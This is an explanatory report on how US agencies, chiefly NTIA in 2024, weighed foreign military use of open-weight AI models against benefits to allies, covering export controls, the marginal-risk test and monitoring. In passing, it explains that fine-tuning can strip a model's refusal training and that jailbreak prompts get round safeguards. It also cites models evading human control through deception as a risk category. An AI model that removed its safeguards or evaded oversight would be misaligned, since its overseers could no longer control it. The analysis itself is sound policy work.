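# National-security reasoning in US government assessments of open-weight AI models

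## What open weights are and why the US government had to take a view

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Meta, Google, Microsoft and smaller developers have released such models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and only lets others use the model. Foreign armies can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else, and since 2023 the US government has had to decide several times whether that is reason enough to stop American developers from publishing weights. It has mostly had in mind China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

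### Weights, and two ways to use a model

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them many times with other numbers called weights, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The developer starts with random weights and runs the model over a huge collection of text, while a training program adjusts the weights little by little to improve the predictions. The trained weights are saved as a set of files. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

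The main official account of the subject is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. NTIA notes that a model's architecture, training data and training procedure also affect how well it performs. But someone who only wants to use the model can do so with the weight files, some code to run them and adequate hardware, without repeating any of the design or training.

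Most people use a model without having its files. They reach it through a website or through software that calls an API (application programming interface), a channel for sending requests to a program on someone else's computer. The request travels to the company's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The company can log the request, refuse it, close the account or withdraw the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a foreign customer of such a service as getting access to a capability without ever possessing the technology.

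There are many options between the two. A developer can give weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages, or publish the weights but keep the training data private (which is why "open-weight" doesn't quite mean "open source"). Some developers attach licences that limit what users may do, though NTIA warns that these can be hard to enforce. Several companies that publish weights hold back their best models.

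### What changes when a developer publishes

NTIA names three consequences of making weights widely available. One is that other people can change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Users can also shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, or merge several models into one. These changes take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to keep widening.

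The same technique removes safeguards. A developer typically teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusal, so the refusals come from the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model on examples of compliance until the refusals disappear, then share the altered version. Users also get around the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and researchers have stripped protections from GPT-4 using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. NTIA treated the difference between open and closed models as one of degree, but large. A hosted service can put filters and account checks around its model, while anyone who downloads a model can switch off whatever protections come with it.

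Once a model's weights are published, the developer also cannot see how people use the model, moderate that use, or cut anyone off. The model runs on machines that users own or rent, so their requests don't pass through the developer's servers. NTIA counted this local operation as a benefit as well as a risk, because it lets hospitals and banks use AI without giving confidential data to a technology company.

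Open weights let a military train a model on its own secret material and run it where no American company can see the questions. This may matter more to a military user than the ability to remove safeguards. An intelligence officer might want a thousand intercepted documents summarised, for example, which a commercial model would not obviously refuse to do. Hospitals also value open weights because they can keep their data confidential, and it is hard to think of a technical change that would prevent military use without also preventing use by hospitals.

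Publication is effectively permanent. A developer can delete its files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can keep copying them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to take down. NTIA saw some room for legal takedown requests, since large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which a court can reach. Such requests help against a careless US business but do very little against a Chinese military laboratory. A government that wants to keep weights from a foreign army therefore has to act before the developer publishes them, when it knows least about what people will do with the model.

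### Export controls, and the exclusion for published information

The United States already had a system for keeping sensitive commercial technology from foreign militaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The State Department regulates weapons exports. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS keeps a list of controlled items and requires a licence for some exports of them, depending on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end user and intended use. Relatively few dual-use exports need a licence.

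In AI, export controls have mainly targeted chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, American companies design the best of them, and customs officers can stop them because they are physical objects. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making them. BIS (2022) cited China's military modernisation (including weapons of mass destruction), human rights abuses, and "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning commercial advances to military use. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, which argues against loosening the controls, reports that Chinese strategists want AI for autonomous weapons and vehicles, quicker selection of targets, and faster analysis of battlefield information. But in December 2025, according to the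 Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government.

Open weights partly undercut US chip controls, which are meant to make it slow and expensive for China to train powerful models. A published model has already been trained and is free to download. The PLA would still need processors to run and fine-tune it, so the controls would still have some effect, but it would need far fewer processors than the original developer did.

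A long-standing exclusion keeps BIS from simply adding published weights to its list. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official online text of the regulation, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include library collections, open conferences and posting on a public website. The law firm ArentFox Schiff applies this to AI in *The Parting Blow*, reasoning that the weights of published open-weight models fall outside the regulations because published software and technology do. BIS's first control on model weights, introduced in January 2025, covered only those of certain advanced closed models.

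The exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays controlled unless it meets further conditions. Files posted online that can be fed directly into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun also stay controlled. The second exception is a fairly close analogy to weights, since it also concerns a file that does something dangerous when a machine runs it, and BIS chose to control such files even after publication. As of August 2026 the regulation contained no such exception for AI models. The phrase about restrictions on dissemination might also matter for weights released under licences that limit redistribution, though ArentFox Schiff's analysis does not address this.

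It is unclear whether an exception would achieve much. According to Tech Policy Press, open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can practically contain their spread after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

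Hosted models also long fell outside export controls, for a different reason. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this the department's consistent position until June 2026, when Commerce ordered the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. So for most of the period neither way of using an American model counted as a controlled export. In practice, though, a company could refuse Chinese customers access to a closed service but could not stop them from using weights it had already published.

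### The task set in October 2023

President Biden formally put the question to the government on October 30, 2023, in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI safety and security. Section 4.6, which covers models whose weights are "widely available", begins by stating that publishing weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of ...". Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to complete two tasks in consultation with the Secretary of State.

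The department had to consult the public about the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits to research (including research into AI safety), and the voluntary, regulatory or international measures that might manage both. It then had to send the president a report with recommendations. The work went to NTIA, whose head is the assistant secretary named in the order. In February 2024, NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and received 332 comments.

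The order applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. To count as one, under the definition in the White House text, a model must:

- have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, which for this purpose means weights;
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts;
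- perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model qualifies even if its developer has fitted safeguards against these uses. This provision and the wording about easy modification make the definition suit open-weight models, which should be judged by how they behave after someone has altered them.

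The order's definition fits the PLA less well. "Dual-use" in export control has always meant civilian and military, but none of the order's three examples is an ordinary military task such as planning logistics or sorting intelligence. The examples are only illustrative, and "a serious risk to security" could certainly cover a stronger Chinese army. Still, section 4.6 never mentions foreign militaries. Biden dealt with adversaries' use of AI in section 4.8, which called for a separate national security memorandum and did not single out open weights. The agency that had to consider publication therefore started from a text mostly about misuse by anyone, and had to add the rivalry between states itself. An official assessment supported doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) records that the Office of the Director of National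 Intelligence assessed in February 2024 that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, as well as mass surveillance.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the NTIA report written under it remained a point of reference, and the disagreement continued.

### Who had to answer

Three of the bodies involved belong to the same department but have different powers. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and can recommend a restriction on weights but cannot impose one. BIS can write binding rules and require licences, within the limits of export-control law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models and reports on what they can do. It has no licensing power, though ArentFox Schiff explains that under the January 2025 rule developers could rely on its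 technical opinions when working out whether the new control covered their model.

In Congress, two committees of the House of Representatives matter most. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export-control legislation, and it had been unhappy with BIS for some time. In a January 2024 report, it described a "fossilized licensing bureaucracy" with a free-trade mentality left over from the post-Cold War years, and wanted officials to be more willing to refuse licences for technology going to adversaries (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). The other is the select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the China select committee. Created by the House in January 2023, it investigates, holds hearings and publishes recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the House floor.

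These bodies started with different concerns. A committee whose subject is the Chinese Communist Party will naturally look first at what China gains from open weights. NTIA's request for comments had already listed benefits: small firms and universities could build on models they could never afford to train, outside experts could inspect them, and people living under authoritarian governments could use them to resist. NTIA also had to ask how much a foreign army gains from downloading another model if it already has comparable ones, a test it called marginal risk. But all of these bodies, whether drafting advice, a licensing rule or a letter to a cabinet secretary, had to consider whether publishing weights helps an adversary's military more than it helps the United States and its allies.

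## How the 2024 NTIA report weighed foreign military use against benefits to allies

NTIA opened a one-month public comment period on February 26, 2024. One question in the Federal Register notice was whether states could use published weights in new ways that threaten security, with defence among the examples, and how this risk compared with that from closed models. Another was how the spread of open weights might support US national-security interests. NTIA also held two public events, and based its July 2024 report "in large part" on these and the 332 comments it received.

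NTIA had chosen its method before the comment period closed. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, a March 21 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, NTIA head Alan Davidson (2024) said the agency had already learned to focus on marginal risk. This meant comparing open models with closed ones and with freely available information.

A public consultation can collect arguments well but reveals little about what foreign armies are doing. The notes to the report's chapter on geopolitics cite comments, published research and a newspaper article, but no intelligence, not even the February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that BIS later relied on.

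### The three conditions, and one army

The marginal-risk test came from academic work on the misuse of AI. In a comment published by the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2024), Rishi Bommasani and other scholars asked NTIA to consider how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. NTIA quoted seventeen comments in favour of this approach, about half of them from technology companies and trade associations.

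NTIA's *Background* chapter adds a comparison with weights that are already public. A risk or benefit counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for dual-use foundation models with widely available weights than for those without.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for lesser AI models and for technologies other than AI.
3. It comes from models that developers will publish in future, over and above those already out.

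NTIA wanted to avoid rules for open models that are stricter than those for equally risky alternatives. It added that it isn't wise to publish an unsafe model just because similar ones exist.

The NTIA did not test a military example against all three conditions. One such example would be a foreign army downloading an American model and fine-tuning it on intercepted messages so that the model can sort and summarise new ones.

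This seems to meet the first condition easily, because using a closed American model would require the army to send its intercepts to a company in the United States. But the army might instead get a closed model from a domestic company. Meta (2024) noted in its comment that the Chinese company Baidu claimed its Ernie 4.0 was more capable than GPT-4. If the army can run Ernie on its own servers, the open American model helps only where it outperforms Ernie. NTIA's wording is unclear about which closed models to use for comparison.

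The second condition is harder to meet because the army could fine-tune a much smaller model on the same intercepts, and that might be good enough for sorting messages. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion weights as outside its scope, while acknowledging that newer small models can match older large ones. As small models improve, the army can do more, but the marginal risk of publishing a large model falls.

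Under the third condition, only the improvement over existing open models counts. In mid-2024 the army could already download Meta's Llama 2 or Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates. If Llama 2 sorts the intercepts fairly well, a successor that sorts them slightly better adds only a little risk. A long series of such releases could transform what the army can do without any one of them failing the test. NTIA did refer to assessing a "set" of future models, which would allow several to be considered together. It also said that this condition mattered mainly for policies that would restrict publication.

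An army's use of a new model probably counts as a marginal risk if the model is substantially better at the army's task than anything already available. Nobody can measure that improvement before the model exists. The test is easier to apply to the kind of misuse scholars first designed it for, such as an amateur trying to make a poison, where a search engine is a sensible baseline. The baseline for an army is what its own country's engineers could build, and outsiders know much less about that.

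### How an American model might help a foreign army

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter begins with the risks of countries regulating open weights differently. If only some countries banned them, those countries would have to block websites that host models, which could split the internet. The stricter countries might also write the standards that others copy. NTIA then turns to what it calls "countries of concern", but names China only in the chapter's notes.

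NTIA's argument about adversaries begins with the money that open American models could save them. Many of these models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so foreign developers could build on them instead of training their own. A company could spend the savings on its products, and a government that would have subsidised training could spend them on education or other technologies. These savings were growing. In a note to its *Background* chapter, NTIA cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, that the cost of training a leading model doubles about every ten months. NTIA cautions in the same note that the saving in computing power depends on how heavily the model is then used, since running it also takes processors.

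Foreign developers can also study a published model to learn how to build a better one. Citing a comment from CNAS, NTIA reported that leading laboratories had used Llama 2's architecture and training process to produce models of similar capability. In that comment, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) specified that the laboratories were Chinese and argued that such lessons can matter for longer than the weights, which lose their value as better models appear. This is a real drawback of openness, but controlling weights would only partly prevent it, because developers also learn from published research. Google, for example, described the transformer, the design behind all the leading language models, in a 2017 paper.

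The NTIA report then lists possible military uses of these models: signal detection, target recognition, data processing, strategic decision-making, combat simulation, transport, jamming, weapon coordination and drone swarms. It cites a 2021 article on military AI by István Szabadföldi, published before Meta released the first Llama. A language model could clearly help process documents, but it is less clear what it would add to jamming or target recognition, where armies already use specialised software. The report does not separate these two kinds of task or estimate the gain for either.

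The report also considered more dangerous future uses, such as AI agents that adapt to their surroundings and weapons that coordinate with one another. It suggested that countries of concern might divide up the work, with one investing in a model for chemical or biological weapons and another in one for disinformation.

NTIA said that some foreign actors were "already experimenting" with military and intelligence applications of this kind. It gives no source for this, though it is arguably the most important factual claim in the chapter.

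Open-weight models are especially convenient for soldiers because they can run where connections are poor. NTIA refers to "network-constrained environments", which would presumably include a ship at sea or a headquarters under electronic attack. Running a model locally also hides a foreign military's work from the American developer. Meta presented local operation as an advantage for the United States, whose agencies could use it for classified work. Local operation therefore favours whichever military uses it better, but NTIA did not assess which one that would be.

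Finally, open weights weaken the controls on chips, since a country that downloads a trained model needs less hardware. NTIA accepted that some releases could directly advance the capabilities that the controls are meant to hold back. Withers pointed out that BIS had cited dual-use foundation models as examples of the systems that justified the chip controls when it updated them in 2023. On this view, one part of the Commerce Department was trying to stop China from training such models while American companies could give them away.

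### Whether a closed model keeps hostile states out

The best evidence in favour of closed models came from OpenAI (2024), which sells access to them. The company told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. It argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the groups could have run the models themselves.

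NTIA repeated the example of state hackers using GPT-4, but noted that these groups had chosen closed models even though open ones were available, so withholding weights doesn't by itself keep adversaries away from American AI. That is true, but the hackers probably chose GPT-4 because it was better than any open model at the time. As open models catch up, state hackers have less reason to use a model whose provider monitors them.

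The example also has limits that neither OpenAI nor NTIA discussed. OpenAI could only report on the groups it had caught. It didn't say whether they switched to an open model afterwards, in which case the disruption would have only briefly inconvenienced them. Cyberattackers can also ask for help with code without revealing much, whereas the army would give American intelligence valuable information by submitting its intercepts.

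OpenAI wanted an American AI industry with both open-weight and closed releases, and did not ask for restrictions. It found too little evidence either to rule out catastrophic risks or to call them imminent. It expected the most advanced capabilities of 2024 to eventually spread widely, including to countries of concern, and urged the government to prepare by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

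Others doubted that America's rivals would want its models. Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, argued that North Korea, Iran and China could all train their own and would be wary of foreign ones. It claimed that China's government did not want to use American open models for fear of hidden security flaws. The evidence for this was weak. The institute cited a Microsoft report to show that these countries would be wary, but elsewhere in the same comment it said the report showed governments, including China's, exploiting models like ChatGPT. NTIA's notes cite a February 2024 New York Times article that states in its headline that China's AI drive depends on American technology. By November 2024, Reuters had reported that researchers, including some affiliated with the PLA, had used a Llama model for military purposes, as CNAS's *The United States Must Win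 The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) recounts.

The institute's argument that rivals can train models themselves was stronger. If they can, an American model matters only to the extent that it lets them do things better or sooner, and that surely differs between China and North Korea. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the policy research organisation RAND advised the government that, before trying to control a model, it should consider which foreign actors could re-create an equally capable one.

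### What allies and the United States stood to gain

NTIA's account of the benefits starts from the same saving in time and money. Building a national AI industry takes data centres, software, trained people and a culture of start-ups. If good American models are free to download, NTIA reasoned, other countries may decide not to build their own, and developers worldwide may build on American technology instead. That would give the United States more influence over international norms for AI, including those that protect human rights.

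NTIA also saw diplomatic benefits in open models. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported them, and expected cooperation with these partners to deepen existing ties. The partners could in turn promote open models in developing countries, which might then use models from countries of concern less, "if at all". NTIA also hoped tools built on American models would be more likely to reflect democratic values, though it conceded this was "not a given".

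These claims are hard to reconcile with the report's claims about risk. NTIA expects an adversary that downloads an American model to save money, learn how the model works and become a stronger competitor, but it expects a friendly country that does the same to give up on building its own and stay within an American ecosystem. Both may happen, depending on the country, but the report never explains why China would learn from Llama while others would only depend on it.

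Withers noted that the argument about dependence also applies to adversaries. Free American models might tempt them to neglect their own research, much as exports of American chips might discourage them from making their own. Withers suggested that, as long as the United States stayed ahead, it could encourage the spread of models equal to or slightly better than China's while discouraging the release of its most advanced ones. This would have let NTIA account for both the risks and the benefits in one policy, but someone would have had to track how good Chinese models were and decide which American ones were too advanced to release.

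Withers did not think open weights favoured the United States overall, because anyone can download them and whoever is behind in AI gains the most from doing so, which in early 2024 meant America's adversaries.

### Were the benefits held to the same standard?

NTIA defined marginal benefits the same way as marginal risks but did not hold the two to the same standard of evidence. In the geopolitical chapter, the part on risks has seven notes and the part on benefits has one, which supports a remark about working with partners to manage risk. NTIA cites nothing to show that the five named economies support open models, that countries using American weights follow American norms, or that a developing country with access to Llama turns down a Chinese alternative. It gives no adoption figures for any model.

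The three conditions would have been hard to meet here too. A ministry in Seoul, for example, might want an AI system for its own documents. Open weights would meet the first condition because the ministry could keep those documents on its own servers, which a closed service may not allow. The second condition depends on whether a smaller model would do. The third depends on what the ministry would gain from the next American release when it already has Llama 2. If Llama 2 already meets its needs, the marginal benefit is as small as the marginal risk from an army that can already sort its intercepts.

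One argument for NTIA's position is that developers probably stay loyal only if they keep getting new models, whereas an army can keep using an old one. If American companies stopped publishing, the ministry might well move to whichever country's open models were best in two years' time. Meta centred its comment on this point, arguing that the "most severe risk" was that the United States would restrict open models while other countries continued to develop them. It pointed to models from Tencent, Alibaba and the Emirates, and noted that unclear American rules on dealing with Huawei had kept US companies out of work on 5G standards and helped Huawei dominate the market.

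This argument came from a company whose strategy was to publish weights, and some of its evidence was foreign companies' claims about their own products. But it identifies a benefit that would meet the third condition, because the benefit depends on future releases. NTIA could have tested the claim, for example by checking which open models developers in Manila or Warsaw were building on and how quickly they switched. It had asked commenters for "relevant facts", but on this subject it received mostly predictions, which it used to make its own.

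A note on fine-tuning in the *Background* chapter of NTIA's report refers to a 2023 paper by Lin and Chen on a language model for Taiwan, an example of how open-weight models can benefit allies. The geopolitical chapter names Taiwan as a partner but doesn't use the example.

### Where the weighing stops

NTIA spends several pages on how a military could use open weights, but concludes that the marginal risk they pose to overall military and intelligence research "is unknown". It also says it is unknown how much American open models help countries of concern develop military or civilian AI. How an adversary's use of these models compares with its own national-security research is also uncertain and depends on the country.

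The agency was equally cautious in its overall assessment. The summary at the end of NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* says that models are changing too fast to conclude whether open weights carry more marginal risks than benefits. Its examples of unsettled questions include how much open weights help people make weapons of mass destruction, whether they help cyberattack or cyberdefence more, and whether they advance safety research more than misuse. The examples do not include the balance between foreign military use and benefits to allies.

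The risk from foreign military use was unknown and the benefit to allies was unproven, so NTIA kept to its default of allowing publication. The *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter of NTIA (2024) advises the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict weights for the time being. When NTIA released the report on July 30, it announced the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available.

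### Who has to prove what

NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but left them open as an option if the government found that the risks "sufficiently outweigh" the benefits. This rule favours publication both when the risks and benefits are equal and when there is too little evidence to compare them. It therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, which the three conditions alone do not do.

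The executive summary makes NTIA's position sound more balanced than it was. In it, NTIA says the evidence cannot definitively show either that restrictions are warranted or that they will never be appropriate. The true opposite of the first claim is that restrictions are not warranted now. Hardly anybody could prove that they will never be appropriate, so supporters of openness concede very little by admitting that the evidence cannot show it.

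There are good reasons for such a default. The US government usually has to justify stopping people from publishing something, and NTIA appealed to a long tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology. Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank opposed to restrictions, argued that the government should learn from earlier disputes over encryption, and that limits on open models would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing the risks. Meta recalled that the government had once restricted exports of some encryption in web browsers and later largely dropped the restrictions. But open models differ from encryption software, which outside scrutiny makes safer for everyone who relies on it. As Withers noted, the danger from a powerful model lies partly in what its operator chooses to do with it, and scrutiny of the weights doesn't remove that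 danger.

The argument against leaving model weights unrestricted by default is that nobody can recall them once they are published. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, accepted in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that the models of the time probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it said there was no reliable way to predict a model's abilities before training, or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards. NTIA similarly acknowledged that evidence of a risk serious enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a model's release. In that case, a government that waited for the evidence would be too late to restrict the first model that warranted it.

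NTIA's solution was to monitor the leading closed models. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it expected open models to match their performance within "months or years", so a dangerous ability should appear first in a model that its developer can still control. Commenters disagreed about how much warning this would give. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated the gap at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes models, counted only about eight months between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Withers thought that rising costs and growing secrecy might widen the gap.

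This could work reasonably well for abilities that developers test, such as finding flaws in software, though it works less well for military use. OpenAI told NTIA that a proper assessment of open weights should include the ways a hostile user might modify them, including by fine-tuning. But no American tester has the PLA's intercepts or other secret data it might train a model on. Withers recommended that the government regularly assess whether adversaries hold such data, a job more for intelligence agencies than for AI laboratories.

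Not all commenters who wanted more caution wanted immediate restrictions. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for better forecasting and for keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose concern was biological weapons, accepted the marginal-risk test and did not propose export controls on the models of 2024. In a comment that NTIA quotes, it asked the government to prepare such controls for use if a sufficiently dangerous model appeared.

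## Why NTIA recommended monitoring and how it was meant to work

NTIA considered three policies for the government: restricting the publication of weights for certain classes of model, monitoring models and building the capacity to respond if one turned out to be dangerous, or accepting and perhaps promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, but also adopted a fair amount from the case for promotion, including subsidies for open models. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, describing the report as "embracing openness".

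### What each policy offered

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* mentions restrictions much milder than a ban, such as export controls on weights, licences for firms that receive them, and official review of a model's licence terms. Another is staged release, where a developer gradually gives more people access while looking for problems. The appeal of restrictions was that people who wanted to adapt a model for harm would find it harder to get one. NTIA's examples were models trained on biological data and advanced models that countries of concern could build on to gain a research advantage.

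Monitoring would give officials time to hire experts and develop tests, so they could deal with particular risks while the country kept the benefits of open weights. NTIA acknowledged that many agencies would need money for it, that small companies might find the obligations expensive, and that compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets. A badly run programme might cost a lot and reduce the risks very little. NTIA also counted it as a drawback that countries of concern would continue building on American models in the meantime.

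A government that favoured openness could leave companies and researchers to find and fix the risks, or it could help with subsidies and procurement rules. This approach would burden developers least, and NTIA thought it might return some AI research from companies to universities. But the government would learn less about the risks and have fewer ways to reduce them.

A foreign army can download an open-weight model on the day of its release whether the government's policy is monitoring or promotion. The two policies differ only in whether the government might stop a later model. The security case for monitoring therefore depends on officials noticing a dangerous model in time and being able to act.

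### Why restriction lost

NTIA recommended monitoring mainly because it lacked evidence, partly because nobody had done the tests. It quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which knew of no study of how much a model trained specifically on material such as virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. Elsewhere NTIA stated flatly that no current model gave more help with such weapons than the internet already did. That may well have been true of the general-purpose models researchers had tested, but they had not tested specially trained ones.

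NTIA's *Recommendations* also argues that a ban would make evidence harder to get, because researchers, regulators and civil society learn about models by working with them. This is a good argument for flaws that people can find by experimenting on weights, such as failing safeguards, although a ban on new releases would still leave researchers with every model already released, and developers could give vetted researchers access to the rest. The argument is weak for foreign military use, because no university laboratory can discover what the PLA does with its copy. Publication can lead to evidence of military use, as with the Reuters report on Llama, but by then the army already has the model.

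NTIA warned, without citing a source, that restrictions could push investment and talent into more permissive countries and strengthen competitors and adversaries. The warning is plausible for a broad ban, which would threaten every start-up that builds on open weights. A rule covering only the few most capable models would affect far fewer people, and NTIA accepted that targeted restrictions might do less harm.

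Restrictions would do little good if other countries kept publishing comparable models. In 2024 this argument rested mostly on a forecast, and it was somewhat at odds with NTIA's own statement that many American open models were better than most closed foreign models. When American models are well ahead, restricting them denies adversaries something they cannot easily get elsewhere. The argument has since become much stronger. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most capable open-weight model in June 2026 was probably Chinese.

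Several commenters also told NTIA that publishing weights might count as speech protected by the First Amendment, since American courts have treated some computer source code that way. One commenter, G.S. Hans, pointed out that AI companies could challenge export restrictions on weights with the reasoning of *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about export controls on encryption code. NTIA also cites an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies that there is any general right to distribute weights. The analogy with source code is uncertain because people write code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read a file of 70 billion numbers.

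NTIA did not try to settle this. In a note to its recommendations, it suggested that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it rested on something a model does, such as evading human control, rather than on what it expresses. NTIA thought existing powers might be enough and named the Export Administration Act, but Congress had repealed most of that act in 2018 when it passed a replacement. Any export rule would also have had to overcome the exclusion of published information from export controls.

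### From evidence to action

The scheme had three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a risk crosses them.

To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits of leading models and, where it had the power, require them. It would also decide which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. NTIA wanted officials to keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have a set of possible responses and one or more early-warning indicators, each with a threshold. An indicator could be technical, like an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, like the availability of materials that a person might combine with a model's advice.

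NTIA said officials should not rely on a single number, such as a model's size, when setting thresholds. Its example was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. That is too few to count as a dual-use foundation model, but it beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including the training data, how many people use the model, and how it performs in tests. Falling training costs might be a reason to set thresholds that cover more models, because smaller ones become dangerous, or fewer, because no government can police everyone who is able to train one.

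NTIA wrote that officials should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Elsewhere it used "sufficiently" instead of "substantially", and it did not explain how to compare risks with benefits. At the extreme, the government could keep a model from the public altogether, even as a hosted service. It could also allow hosted access but forbid publication of the weights, or require sites like Hugging Face to keep restricted files off their platforms. NTIA expected that the most effective measures would often not involve restricting the weights, and its examples included controls on dangerous materials and better filters for fraudulent emails. It thought restrictions on weights would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to similar ones.

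Little of this existed in 2024. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and it proposed no actual thresholds.

### The policymaking runway

The scheme relies on the delay between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Suppose testers find in January that a closed model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. If open models usually follow eight months later, the government has until September to decide whether to stop anyone from publishing a model with that capability and, if so, to act.

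Closed models serve as an early warning because they have been ahead of open ones and their developers can still withdraw them. NTIA also recommended that officials track the weaknesses that persist in open models and compare how fast open and closed models improve on complex tasks, which would show when an open model was about to catch up.

Testing, debate over the results, drafting a rule and perhaps a court case all have to fit into the runway. NTIA took nine months just to consult the public and write its report. CAISI's figures for the leading Chinese open model of June 2026 imply a runway of roughly four to six months, so a government working at its 2024 pace would still be reviewing public comments when the open model was released.

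The lead time is also less useful if a Chinese company publishes the open model, because the United States could not forbid the release. It could still use the time to repair its own software.

### The decision grid

NTIA's appendix contains a worked template for a single risk, which is that AI models increase the number of people able to make a weapon and so raise the chance that a malicious person inside the United States makes and uses one. NTIA described the template as a demonstration of how decisions might work, not a proposal for specific thresholds.

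The template has two indicators. One is how much specialised knowledge a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from doctoral level to that of an average adult. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from those that suppliers may sell only to licensed buyers to those sold in a local shop. Testers would probe leading open and closed models, and scientists would judge how much the models helped.

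The grid then lists possible responses to each combination. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who use sensitive data, such as biological or chemical data, to fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
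|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

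In NTIA's example, a person with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon and can buy the materials from a specialist supplier with no legal burden. The grid's options are to restrict certain models or to restrict the materials. The responsible agency would decide which to recommend, if either.

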